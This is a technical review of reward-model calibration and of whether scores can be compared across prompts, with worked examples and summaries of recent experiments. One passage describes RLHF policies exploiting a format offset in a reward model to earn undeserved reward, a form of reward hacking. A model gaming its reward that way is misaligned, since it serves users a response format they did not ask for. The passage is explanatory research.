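Suppose two reward models each order 75 of 100 held-out pairs correctly, a pairwise accuracy of 75 percent. The first model's scores for the two responses in a pair always differ by 1.1, which implies a 75 percent chance that the higher-scoring response wins. The second model's scores always differ by 4, which implies a 98 percent chance. A developer who asks for a second label whenever the predicted chance of error exceeds 5 percent would recheck every pair with the first model and none with the second, although both models are wrong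 on a quarter of the pairs.

The usual measure of this difference is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |observed frequency in bin m − average prediction in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. In this example each model makes only one prediction about its choices, so there is one bin. The ECE is |0.75 − 0.75| = 0 for the first model and |0.75 − 0.98| = 0.23 for the second.

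The order in which a dataset lists the two responses can distort this calculation. Many datasets put the preferred response first, so the first response always wins in every bin. Computing the ECE from the probability that the first response wins would then give 0.375 for the first model, even though it is perfectly calibrated. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by counting every pair in both orders, with the label reversed the second time.

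A model can have a low ECE without being useful. A model that gives every response the same score predicts 50 percent for every pair. If each pair is counted in both orders, the first response wins exactly half the time, so the ECE is zero. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives its preferred response a 75 percent chance of winning in every pair, but is right on 95 percent of coding pairs and 55 percent of poetry pairs. Its ECE is zero on a dataset with equal numbers of each.

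### Rescaling by a constant

Dividing all the second model's scores by 3.64 reduces its margins from 4 to 1.1 and its ECE from 0.23 to zero. This is called temperature scaling, and the divisor is the temperature. Real margins vary from pair to pair, so a developer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest loss on held-out pairs.

The pairs must be held out because memorisation hides overconfidence. If the second model has memorised its training pairs, it may order all of them correctly with margins of 4. It would then predict 98 percent on those pairs and be right 100 percent of the time, so it would look slightly underconfident. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a study of models that choose among fixed options, reserves every fifth row of its validation data only for fitting temperatures.

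*Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found that fitting one temperature per model cut the ECE by a factor of between 2.8 and 6.0. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Rescaling did not change which decisions each model was least sure of, so a human reviewer with time to check only those would have checked the same ones as before. Rescaling a reward model also corrects the stated chance of error without making the errors easier to find.

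A single temperature cannot correct a model that is underconfident about code and overconfident about poetry, because raising it worsens the underconfidence and lowering it worsens the overconfidence. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function that never decreases to the observed win rates, so it can correct a model that is overconfident only at large margins. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a single fitted curve cannot capture differences between kinds of prompt. The corrected probabilities may also stop following the Bradley–Terry formula, in which case differences between scores no longer give the log odds of winning.

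### An early test on human preferences

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested the calibration of Anthropic's early reward models. They grouped held-out pairs by margin and compared each group's accuracy with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness labels followed the curve very closely. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly underconfident.

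Calibration matters when the scores are used in reinforcement learning, because a policy's lead in score over another model should then predict how often people prefer its responses. A one-unit lead corresponds to about 174 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players.

A reward model can learn correct probabilities even when each training pair has only one label. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones, and a neural network tends to give similar margins to similar pairs. Suppose 100 training pairs each contrast a clear explanation with a slightly muddled one, and labellers pick the clear one in 70. A network that treats these pairs alike learns the same margin as it would from one pair with 100 such labels, but it loses the 70% rate if it memorises each label.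 Good calibration on new pairs, without any rescaling, is therefore some evidence that a model has not simply memorised its labels. Bai and colleagues typically trained for a single epoch, which left little opportunity for memorisation.

Their result has two limits. Labellers rated how strongly they preferred a response, and the researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest preference rating, which removed near ties from both training and testing. Including these would probably have lowered the accuracy at any given margin. The probabilities also describe the choices of particular crowdworkers, with whom Anthropic's own researchers agreed only about 63 percent of the time.

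A reward model that was well calibrated on one kind of text could be poorly calibrated on another. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model was right on 86 percent of a separate set of comparisons, but in a few of its mistakes it scored a polished, misleading response far above one that admitted ignorance. People had written the worst of these examples by hand, while all the training responses came from language models.

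### Matching a label and matching people

A predicted win probability of 75 percent can have two meanings. If the comparison has a fixed correct label, as when only one of two solutions to an equation is right, it can mean that the model picks the correct response in three quarters of such cases. If readers' preferences differ, as with two short stories, it can mean that 75 percent of readers would prefer the first.

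With one label per pair, a calibration test cannot show whether a model has met the second target. Suppose a model gives its choice a 75 percent chance of winning on each of many pairs. In one population, 75 percent of people agree with the model on each pair. In another, everyone agrees with it on three quarters of the pairs and disagrees on the rest. The table shows the expected results for each population, ignoring sampling error in the ECE.

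| Measure | Opinion divided on every pair | Everyone unanimous on every pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one label per pair | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| ECE, one label per pair | 0 | 0 |
| Average squared error, one label per pair | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Average squared error, four labels per pair | 0.047 | 0.188 |
| Average squared error, whole population asked | 0 | 0.188 |

The squared error is the square of the gap between the predicted and observed shares of labels. The model describes the first population perfectly. In the second, it is wrong about every pair, by 25 percentage points when people agree with it and by 75 when they don't. The first three rows are still identical for the two populations, and the difference appears only when several people label the same pair.

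Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, prove the general result behind these numbers. The expected squared error measured with n labels per pair equals the true error plus a term due only to the limited number of labels. If a share p of people prefer the first response in a pair, that term is p(1 − p)/n. It is the same for every model, so a developer can still use the measured error to choose between models. The absolute size of the measured error, however, shows little about how well a model reflects people's opinions unless n is large.

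Datasets that collect several labels per pair often keep only the majority's choice, which changes what the labels measure. If 60 percent of people prefer response A and five of them vote, the majority chooses A 68 percent of the time. With 101 voters, this rises to about 98 percent. A reward model calibrated to these labels would predict 68 percent or 98 percent depending on the size of the panel, even though 60 percent of people prefer A in both cases.

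Halpern and colleagues instead train on the shares. They also replace the single score with an ensemble of reward models, each with a weighted vote for whichever response it scores higher. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if the share of votes for a response matches the share of people who prefer it. They train ensembles of eight models on each of four datasets, three with human labels and one with votes from other reward models. They add one model at a time, focusing each new model's training on the pairs that the existing ensemble predicts worst.

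Ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error than the best possible single model. However, that comparison counts only which response the single model prefers, so the model can predict only 0 or 100 percent. On a pair that divides people 75 to 25, its squared error is at least 0.0625. An ordinary reward model with a margin of 1.1 on the same pair predicts 75 percent, with no error. The comparison therefore does not show that one score per response is too little to match people's opinions on pairs. The ensemble's purpose is instead to train a separate policy on each reward model, so that the policies together reflect a range of opinions.

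A margin of zero, or a win probability of 50%, may mean that people are evenly divided or that the training data contained nothing relevant to the pair. Developers often try to distinguish these cases by training several reward models from different starting points. If ten models all give a pair a margin near zero, people probably disagree about it. If the margins range from −3 to 3, the training data were not enough to determine the margin, even if the average is zero. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident only if the ranges of plausible scores for the two responses don't overlap. In its comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty, the language model's size and prior training generally mattered more than the choice of method.

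### Benchmarks with clear-cut labels

Most published tests of reward models deliberately exclude examples whose right answer is disputed. In building RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues kept a factuality label only if two language models independently agreed on it. They used programs to check whether responses obeyed precise instructions, and checked every mathematics question by hand. For the focus questions, they produced off-topic responses by having a language model alter the prompt. This approach suits a test of accuracy, because the right answers are clear, but it makes calibration figures hard to interpret.

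Suppose a reward model's margin is 1.1 on ordinary pairs, which implies a 75 percent chance that its choice is right, and labellers agree with 75 percent of its choices. On a benchmark of pairs with an obvious winner, its margins are still 1.1 but it is right 90 percent of the time, so its ECE rises from zero to 0.15. Doubling every score would bring the ECE on the benchmark back to zero, because a margin of 2.2 implies 90 percent, but it would make the model overconfident by 15 percentage points on ordinary pairs.

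The bias can also run the other way. A benchmark built from cases that mislead reward models will make them look overconfident, even if their probabilities are right for the responses they usually score. Calibration refers to a particular population of pairs, and a temperature fitted to one population can be wrong for another. *WildReward* (2026), whose reward model learns from ordered grades, reports an ECE of only 2.76 percent on the normal cases of RM-Bench, but it fitted the rescaling to half of those cases.

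### From pairs to rankings

Choosing the best of several answers calls for the probability that a response beats all the others at once. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, define several levels of calibration for such predictions:

- **Full-rank calibration** concerns complete rankings. Whenever a model predicts a particular set of probabilities for all the possible rankings, the rankings occur with those frequencies.
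- **Rankwise calibration** considers one ranking at a time. Among all cases where the model gives the ranking A, B, C a 20 percent chance, that ranking occurs 20 percent of the time.
- **Sub-k calibration** concerns the order of any k of the responses. With k = 2 it is pairwise calibration.
- **Top-k calibration** concerns the first k places. With k = 1 it covers only which response comes first.

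They prove that full-rank calibration guarantees all the others, but that neither pairwise nor top-1 calibration guarantees the other. If half of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, a model that gives all three the same score is pairwise calibrated. But it is not top-1 calibrated, because it gives each response a one in three chance of coming first and nobody ranks B first.

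Some of their experiments give evidence on whether using a single scale makes the probabilities less accurate. They trained a separate classifier for each pair of items, using rankings of films and of political parties, and the resulting pairwise probabilities were well calibrated. When they converted these probabilities into one strength per item, calibration became poor. The datasets were small (602 rankings of films and 170 of parties), but the result is what one would expect if people's preferences do not quite fit on one scale.

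They then tested the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They converted the scores of each question's four responses into top-1 probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses:

P(response i is best) = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

For scores of 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5, this gives 69, 25 and 6 percent. (The formula in their appendix omits the exponentials and would give 80, 40 and −20 percent. This is presumably a typo, since they call the probabilities Plackett–Luce.) They pooled the predictions for all four responses to every question and sorted them into ten equal-width bins. They left out the Ties domain, where questions have several correct answers.

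Well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate. Calibration was most strongly associated with the overall leaderboard score, but some models ranked higher on one measure than on the other. Thies and colleagues conclude that calibration captures an aspect of quality that accuracy misses.

Part of the association may be arithmetic. Suppose every reward model gives its first choice a 95 percent chance and divides the other 5 percent equally among the remaining responses. A model that is right 85 percent of the time has an ECE of 0.05, and one that is right 65 percent of the time has an ECE of 0.15. The more accurate model is better calibrated only because both are equally confident. Fitting a temperature for each reward model on separate questions before computing the ECE would show how much of the association remains, and would also remove differences that come only from the units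 of the scores.

The association was strongest for the focus and safety questions and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that the quality of an on-topic or safe response varies gradually, so a model's confidence can follow it, whereas one slip makes a mathematical solution wrong. A simpler explanation is that focus and safety make up 54 percent of the questions they used, and mathematics and precise instructions only 19 percent. The larger domains have more influence on the pooled ECE, and their accuracy figures contain less random error.

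### Learning the strength of a preference

A calibrated model, such as the one that gives every response the same score, can still have learned very little about how far apart responses are. Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring this separately with the Pearson distance correlation. This is the correlation between the true distance separating two responses and the distance between their predicted scores, ignoring which response is ahead. A value of 1 means the predicted distances follow the true ones perfectly, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about them. If the true distances for three pairs are 1, 2 and 3 and the predicted distances are 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is 1, even though the model is badly overconfident. Unlike the ECE, the measure does not depend on the units of the scores.

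Computing it exactly requires the true distances, which are known only for artificial data. In simulations, ordinary Bradley–Terry models trained on bare labels had correlations well above zero, so they had learned something about spacing as well as order, at least where a true utility existed.

ResponseRank, the training method that Kaufmann and colleagues propose, adds information about the strength of each preference, such as how long the labeller took to decide. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so if a labeller takes 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 seconds over another, training encourages a larger margin for the first. The method compares times only within groups, such as the comparisons made by one labeller, because some people are generally slower. In the simulations, it needed 61 to 83 percent as much data to match Bradley–Terry training.

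On real data from MultiPref, which has four labels for every pair, treating agreement among the labellers as a sign of a strong preference raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. Using labellers' own statements of how strongly they felt raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response times did not help. The response times may have been uninformative because the labellers also had to justify their choices and answer further questions.

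These gains are in accuracy, so they show that information about preference strength helps a reward model order new responses, but not that its scores are correctly spaced. The signal that worked best also requires several labels for each pair, which most preference datasets don't have.

### One score on its own

Even perfect calibration applies only to the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so a single score does not imply a probability. For example, if the model is calibrated, a response scored at 3.0 should beat one scored at 1.9 three times in four and lose to one scored at 4.1 three times in four.

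Prompt offsets affect neither the training loss nor the ECE, so a model can be calibrated on pairs of poems and on pairs of computer programs even if it scores every program, good or bad, above every poem.

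## Whether scores for different prompts can be compared

Developers often filter a dataset by keeping the responses with the highest raw scores, regardless of prompt. If a reward model scored every program above every poem, this filter would keep only programs.

Different training data could prevent such scores. As Sun and colleagues point out, both responses in a comparison need not answer the same prompt, so labellers could compare programs with poems. Ordinary preference datasets contain no such pairs, and reinforcement learning gives developers little reason to collect them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that when training penalises a policy for drifting from the original language model, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

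π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the original model and β is the strength of the penalty. A prompt offset c(x) multiplies this quantity by exp(c(x)/β) for every response to the prompt, so the probabilities stay the same.

Pooled selection is different. Suppose a pool contains two responses to prompt P and two to prompt Q, and people have rated all four.

| Response | Raw score | Human rating | Score minus prompt's mean |
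|---|---|---|---|
| P, first | 4.0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| P, second | 3.5 | 3 | −0.25 |
| Q, first | 1.0 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Q, second | 0.2 | 0 | −0.40 |

Keeping the two responses with the highest raw scores selects both responses to P, which have a mean rating of 3.5. Subtracting each prompt's mean score before selecting keeps one response to each prompt, with a mean rating of 3.0. The subtraction doesn't change the order within each prompt. It makes the selection worse here because the responses to P are better, and it removes the difference in scores that reflects this.

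If the reward model had added 5 to both of Q's scores, the raw scores would select both responses to Q, which have a mean rating of 1.0. Subtracting each prompt's mean score would raise the mean rating of the selected responses to 3.0. Whether to subtract therefore depends on how much of a prompt's mean score reflects the quality of its responses and how much is an arbitrary offset. We can determine this from ratings but not from preference pairs.

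### Selecting from a pool of rated responses

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski built their Poolwise protocol around this kind of selection. They score every response in a pool, keep a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones, and average the human ratings of those. Their main pool comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which one annotator rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The pool has 378 prompts with four responses each, and they kept 30 percent, or 454 responses.

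They tested six reward models with 7 to 8 billion weights, three trained on preference pairs and three on ratings. They then repeated the selection after subtracting an estimate of each prompt's mean score. They estimated this mean by having two small language models write twelve further responses to the prompt and averaging the scores of those responses. Because the candidates were not included in the average, no candidate could raise the baseline for its own score.

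| Reward model | Trained on | Mean rating, raw scores | Change after subtraction | Selection replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3) | Pairs | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50 percent |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1) | Pairs | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50 percent |
| Tulu 3 | Pairs | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38 percent |
| URM | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31 percent |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28 percent |
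| DPA | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23 percent |

Random selection would give a mean rating of 2.83, and selecting by the ratings would give 3.73. Selecting by raw scores achieved between 41 and 56 percent of the possible improvement over random selection. After the subtraction, the newer Skywork model's share fell from 49 to 13 percent. Half of the responses it selected were replaced, and the replacements had a mean rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the responses they replaced. The subtraction worsened every model's results at every selection rate from 10 to 70 percent.

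The subtraction shifted the selection towards prompts with worse responses. Depending on the reward model, the third of prompts with the highest average response ratings lost between 29 and 102 of the 454 places, while the third with the lowest gained between 28 and 91.

The models trained on pairs did almost as well with raw scores as those trained on ratings, although the pairwise loss does not constrain each prompt's offset. Familiarity with HelpSteer does not explain this, because the dataset was in the documented training data of ArmoRM and DPA but not in that of Tulu 3 or the older Skywork model.

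Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also looked for a better way to combine the two parts of a score. Using half of the prompts, they fitted the formula

predicted rating = a + b₁ · (score − reference mean) + b₂ · (reference mean)

and used it to select responses to the other half. The mean rating changed by between −0.011 and +0.018 relative to raw scores. The best result from any of their calibrators was a gain of 0.024, with a 95 percent interval from −0.022 to 0.051. With only 189 prompts in each half, the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement, but it gives no sign that raw scores weight the two parts badly.

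The prompt-level part of the score and the differences within prompts were each useful alone. Predictors using only the prompt-level part selected responses with mean ratings of 3.02 to 3.15, well above random selection. For the two Skywork models, these predictors did better (3.05 and 3.15) than those using only the differences within prompts (2.94 for both). Pairwise training constrains only those differences, so for these two models, the part of the score it leaves unconstrained was more useful for this task.

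Most of the raw scores' errors also come from comparisons between prompts. Keeping each reward model's order within every prompt, but using the human ratings to decide how many responses to take from each prompt, would raise the mean rating by another 0.36 to 0.48. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only 0.035 to 0.055. The first gain is somewhat inflated, because each rating comes from a single annotator and is noisy, and this procedure would select partly on that noise.

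### Summaries and checkable instructions

The same subtraction usually did harm when the measure of quality was not a helpfulness rating. In the RoSE dataset, eight systems summarised 500 news articles, and each summary is graded from 0 to 1 by how much of a reference summary's content it contains. The subtraction lowered the average grade of the selected summaries for five of the six reward models, by up to 0.052, though for Tulu 3 the drop was small enough to be chance. For ArmoRM, the average rose by 0.003, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.015, so the subtraction probably made little difference.

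IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated six responses to each prompt. For all six reward models, subtracting the reference means reduced the share of selected responses that followed the prompt's instructions, by 6 to 11 percentage points.

On 218 of these prompts all six responses passed the check, and on 54 all six failed. So for half the prompts, the choice of response could not change the pass rate, but the choice of which prompts to include could. Selecting by raw score did well here partly because it picked more prompts with easier instructions. That suits someone who wants a set of correct responses, but a developer who trains on the set may have too few difficult tasks.

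### How pairs can produce a shared scale

Training on pairs can make scores comparable across prompts if the reward model measures quality with the same features for every prompt. Suppose one feature counts factual errors, and training gives that feature a weight of −0.8. If two answers to one prompt contain zero and one errors, they score 0 and −0.8. If two answers to another prompt contain three and four errors, they score −2.4 and −3.2. The scores put all four answers in the right order, even though labellers never compared answers to different prompts, because the model applies the weight it learned from comparisons within prompts to every answer.

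An arbitrary offset requires a feature that is the same for every response to a prompt, such as whether the prompt asks for code. If the features are fixed and training adjusts only the linear head, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight w_k of feature φ_k is

−[1 − σ(margin)] · [φ_k(x, y⁺) − φ_k(x, y⁻)]

For a feature that depends only on the prompt, the second bracket is zero, so training leaves its weight at its random starting value. The loss therefore allows very large offsets without producing them. In practice, developers train the whole network, including the features, so offsets can still arise as side effects of learning something else.

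Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, suggest a similar explanation for their results. They collected 4,000 prompts covering general chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, had five language models each generate 32 responses per prompt, and computed the average score. They then tried to predict this average from the prompt alone, using a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in an off-the-shelf embedding of the prompt. If every prompt had its own random offset, these predictions would mostly fail.

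For OpenAssistant's reward model, which was trained on pairs, the predictions explained 46 to 59 percent of the variance in average score on new prompts, depending on which language model wrote the responses. They also explained 19 to 50 percent of the variance within each category of prompt, so they did more than distinguish between categories such as mathematics and chat.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculation. Preference datasets typically have many prompts and few responses to each, so a network may generalise best by using a single scale for all prompts. Alternatively, labellers may tend to reject some kinds of response, such as refusals, regardless of the prompt, which would give scores for different prompts a common low point.

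An offset can be predictable without reflecting quality. If a reward model added 3 to the score of every response about code, that offset would be easy to predict from an embedding. Hasanaliyev and colleagues also used their predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the highest expected score. This worked well, but it isn't evidence that scores are comparable between prompts, because the language models are compared on the same prompt and any offset cancels.

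### Quality, topic and length

A prompt's responses may have a high mean score because they are good, because they share some feature that the reward model scores highly, or because the prompt itself raises the score of any response to it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired the same responses with different prompts to separate these causes.

They first replaced every prompt with a single generic instruction. Responses to the same original prompt still tended to get similar scores, so part of the difference in scores between prompts comes from what their responses have in common, such as subject or format. With the real prompts, a prompt's mean score on HelpSteer correlated with its mean human rating at 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the reward model. With the generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The part of the difference that tracks human ratings therefore depends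 on how the responses relate to what the user asked. However, the generic instruction is unusual input and may have disrupted the scores in other ways.

The correlations with the real prompts are somewhat inflated, because a single unusual response affects both a prompt's mean score and its mean rating. When the researchers compared the scores for half of each prompt's responses with the ratings for the other half, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.31. The human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the reward models came fairly close to what these noisy ratings allow.

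Tests that paired each response with the wrong prompt confirmed that scores depend heavily on whether the response fits the prompt. Most of these tests used HelpSteer2, a later dataset of rated responses. Random wrong prompts lowered the average score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. In 88 to 99 percent of cases, a response scored higher with its own prompt than with any of four wrong ones.

To test for the offset itself, the researchers also scored the same stock reply to every prompt, one that thanked the user for the question and promised to help. A pure prompt offset would raise this reply's score as much as any other response's. The correlation between the stock reply's score and the mean score of the prompt's real responses was 0.26 to 0.40 for models trained on pairs and −0.30 to 0.18 for models trained on ratings. Pure offsets therefore seem to explain a modest part of the differences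 between prompts, and a larger part in models trained on pairs, as expected from the loss. The evidence is indirect because the stock reply is a better answer to a vague greeting than to a request for code.

Some of the differences in score between prompts have no apparent basis in quality. When the researchers divided the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts at their median length, all 17 scoring models they tested gave lower average scores to responses to the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings of the two groups differed by only 0.05 points, which could be chance. Dividing the prompts by topic produced smaller differences, under 0.15 standard deviations. Response length did not explain much either, since adjusting for it changed the share of score variance that lies between prompts by at most 0.05.

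Offsets can also distort measurements of other biases. Lamparth and colleagues point out that adding offsets to a reward model's scores changes a common estimate of how strongly the model depends on a feature such as length, even though the best policy stays the same. If long prompts get long responses and have low offsets, the model will appear to penalise length more than it does when choosing between two responses to one prompt. Lamparth and colleagues give a version of the estimate that offsets do not affect.

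### Offsets that attach to a format

An offset that a network learns from both the prompt and its responses can distort comparisons even between responses to the same prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a dataset in which requests for an academic paper always get academic papers and requests for a short brief always get briefs. A network trained on these pairs cannot separate an offset for the request from an offset for the format, because each request always occurs with the same format.

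Suppose the network adds an offset of 3 to responses in the format of an academic paper and 0 to those in the format of a brief. Neither offset affects any training pair. During reinforcement learning, though, a policy may respond to a request for a brief with an academic paper on the right subject. That response gets the extra 3 points and may score higher than a good brief. Further training would push the policy towards writing academic papers whatever the user requests. Wang and colleagues report that when they used RLHF in commercial products, they noticed language models developing such a preference for one format.

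In one example from Wang and colleagues, the prompt is a request for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technology article (−3.01) higher than an actual advertisement (−3.15). Wang and colleagues then trained a model with a second linear head, which predicts the mean score of the responses from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They subtract this prediction from each score before reinforcement learning. The new model correctly scored the advertisement (−4.19) higher than the article (−5.76).

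The second head reads only the prompt, so subtracting its prediction shifts both responses' scores by the same amount and cannot have changed their order. The improvement must have come from how the extra training term changed the network. That term penalises the squared gap between each score and the predicted mean, so it also discourages large score differences between responses to the same prompt.

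This kind of error probably matters mainly in close cases. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that scores fell by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations when they paired a response with a related prompt that asked for something else. An offset for a format would have to be larger than that drop to reward a response of the wrong kind. This could happen when a policy has had many chances to find responses that are nearly right.

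The harm that subtraction did on HelpSteer is consistent with the results of Wang and colleagues. They subtract an estimated mean to prepare scores for policy training, which doesn't use differences between prompts. Pooled selection depends on those differences, and subtraction removes the useful ones along with the arbitrary ones.

### When the ratings barely differ between prompts

Subtracting each prompt's mean score can remove useful information only if quality varies between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated what share of the variance in human helpfulness ratings and in reward model scores lies between prompts.

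| Share of variance between prompts | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Scores from the six reward models | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.64 |

(The estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance when the true share is near zero. On the much larger training part of HelpSteer2, it was 0.02.)

In both datasets, the reward models' scores vary far more between prompts than the human ratings do. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings hardly differ between prompts, so they cannot explain the differences in scores. This fits the view that a prompt's mean score reflects quality but also much else.

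Subtracting a baseline also affected the correlation between scores and ratings differently in the two datasets. For this comparison, the researchers used the other rated responses to each prompt as the baseline. On HelpSteer, the correlation fell by between 0.08 and 0.15 for all six models. On HelpSteer2, it rose slightly for four models and fell for two.

The mean rating of the top 30 percent nevertheless fell for all six models on HelpSteer2, by 0.01 to 0.24 points. HelpSteer2 has only two responses to each prompt, so the baseline was the other response's score. Subtracting that score makes a mediocre response look good if the other one is terrible, which lowers the quality of the selection even if the offsets are useless. This part of the experiment therefore can't show whether the offsets helped.

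The two sets of ratings may differ because HelpSteer's annotators rated each response independently, while HelpSteer2's rated the responses to a prompt in sequence. HelpSteer2's annotators may have judged the second response partly against the first, which would remove differences between prompts much as a comparison does. The correlation of −0.08 between the ratings of the two responses in HelpSteer2 is consistent with this. But the datasets also used different raters and different sources of responses, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski say they cannot separate these causes.

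Raw scores can also miss differences in quality between prompts. The researchers tested the reward models on comments under Reddit posts, using votes as the measure of quality. Average votes for one half of a post's comments correlated at 0.54 with average votes for the other half, so posts differed consistently. The reward models' scores for one half correlated at only 0.00 to 0.09 with votes for the other. Votes depend partly on how many people see a post, which a reward model cannot infer from the text.

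*WildReward* reports another case in which models trained on pairs did relatively badly. Its test set has 948 responses from real conversations, labelled as accepted or rejected according to what the user wrote next. The measure was the probability that an accepted response from one conversation scores higher than a rejected response from another. *WildReward*'s own model, which learned from ordered grades, did significantly better than several models trained on pairs. However, the model's training labels and the test labels came from nearly the same procedure. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's HelpSteer experiment, the *WildReward* model selected responses with a mean rating of 3.24, within the range of the other six models, and lost 0.165 points after the subtraction.

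### A high correlation that hides poor choices

Scores can also be more informative about differences between prompts than about differences between responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to rate four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, then compared its ratings with the dataset's reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses, but 0.27 after Landesberg removed each prompt's average.

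Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.53 between GPT-5's average scores for the prompts and the reference averages. GPT-5 was therefore better at telling which prompts had good responses than at telling which response to a prompt was best. When it chose one of the four responses to a prompt, its improvement over random choice was only 21 percent of what a perfect judge would have achieved.

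One reason was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings, so two responses to the same prompt often tied. When Landesberg asked it to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60 to 4 percent of pairs, and it achieved 61 percent of the possible improvement in choosing between two responses, up from 21 percent. GPT-5 could therefore distinguish many of the responses it had rated equally.

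GPT-5 was following an instruction to rate responses on a stated scale, so its results are weak evidence about offsets learned from pairs. They do show that correlation over a whole pool can be high even when choices within prompts are poor, just as pairwise accuracy can be high when comparisons between prompts are poor. A developer therefore needs to measure performance both within and between prompts. The share of variance between prompts can't replace either measurement. Adding a constant to one prompt's scores can change which responses pooled selection keeps, while stretching the scale unevenly, for instance by widening only the gaps among high scores, can change the share of variance without changing the selection.

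### Fixed cut-offs and training on the selection

Filtering by a fixed cut-off works only if a score means the same thing from one dataset to another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a cut-off for each of six reward models so that 30 percent of responses in one half of HelpSteer passed. With the same cut-offs, 26 to 35 percent passed in the other half. On HelpSteer2, 46 to 60 percent passed for five of the six models, so a developer who expected to keep 30 percent would have kept up to twice as many.

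More of the responses in HelpSteer2 may have deserved to pass, so this does not prove that the scores had lost their meaning. The accepted responses had mean ratings of 3.19 to 3.39 in HelpSteer2, against 3.17 to 3.38 in the half of HelpSteer used to set the cut-offs. But of the responses that passed Tulu 3's cut-off, 6.7 percent had a rating below 2 in HelpSteer2, compared with 0.4 percent in HelpSteer. This comparison is approximate because the two datasets used different raters and procedures.

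Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also checked whether a better selection produces a better language model. They filtered one pool of training data by raw score and again after subtraction, and the two selections shared only 30 percent of their combined responses. They then trained a language model with 1.7 billion weights on preference data from each selection. Judges found no difference between the two trained models, but neither clearly beat the original model, which each trained model was preferred to in only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons. The judges also often changed their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. The test was therefore too weak to show whether selecting better responses improves the trained model.

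## Training signals that tie scores to an absolute standard

Raw scores from pair-trained models can often be compared across prompts, but nothing in the training data guarantees it. Developers who need a zero point shared across prompts can set one by collecting ratings, ordered grades, comparisons between responses to different prompts, or labels from annotators who have the option to reject every response.

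### Ratings and the mean of each prompt

A model that learns from ratings usually minimises the squared difference between its score and the rating. For the responses to one prompt, this loss splits into two parts. If e is the error on a response (its score minus its rating) and ē is the average error, then

mean squared error = mean of (e − ē)² + (mean score − mean rating)²

Suppose four responses have ratings of 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the model scores them at 3, 2, 2 and 1. The model has the order and the gaps right, so the first part of the loss is zero. It scores every response one point too low, so the second part is 1. Training on pairs has no equivalent of the second part, so it would not penalise this error.

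Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested what the second part of the loss contributes. They trained three versions of a model with 1.7 billion weights on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, each with four rated responses. The first version used each prompt's correct mean rating, the second used mean ratings shuffled between prompts, and the third left out the second part. Everything else was the same, and they trained each version five times. Each model then selected the top 30 percent of the responses to 1,123 new prompts.

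| Target for the prompt's mean score | Mean rating of selection | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mean rating | 3.35 | 75.3 percent |
| Another prompt's mean rating | 3.23 | 74.7 percent |
| None | 3.23 | 76.1 percent |

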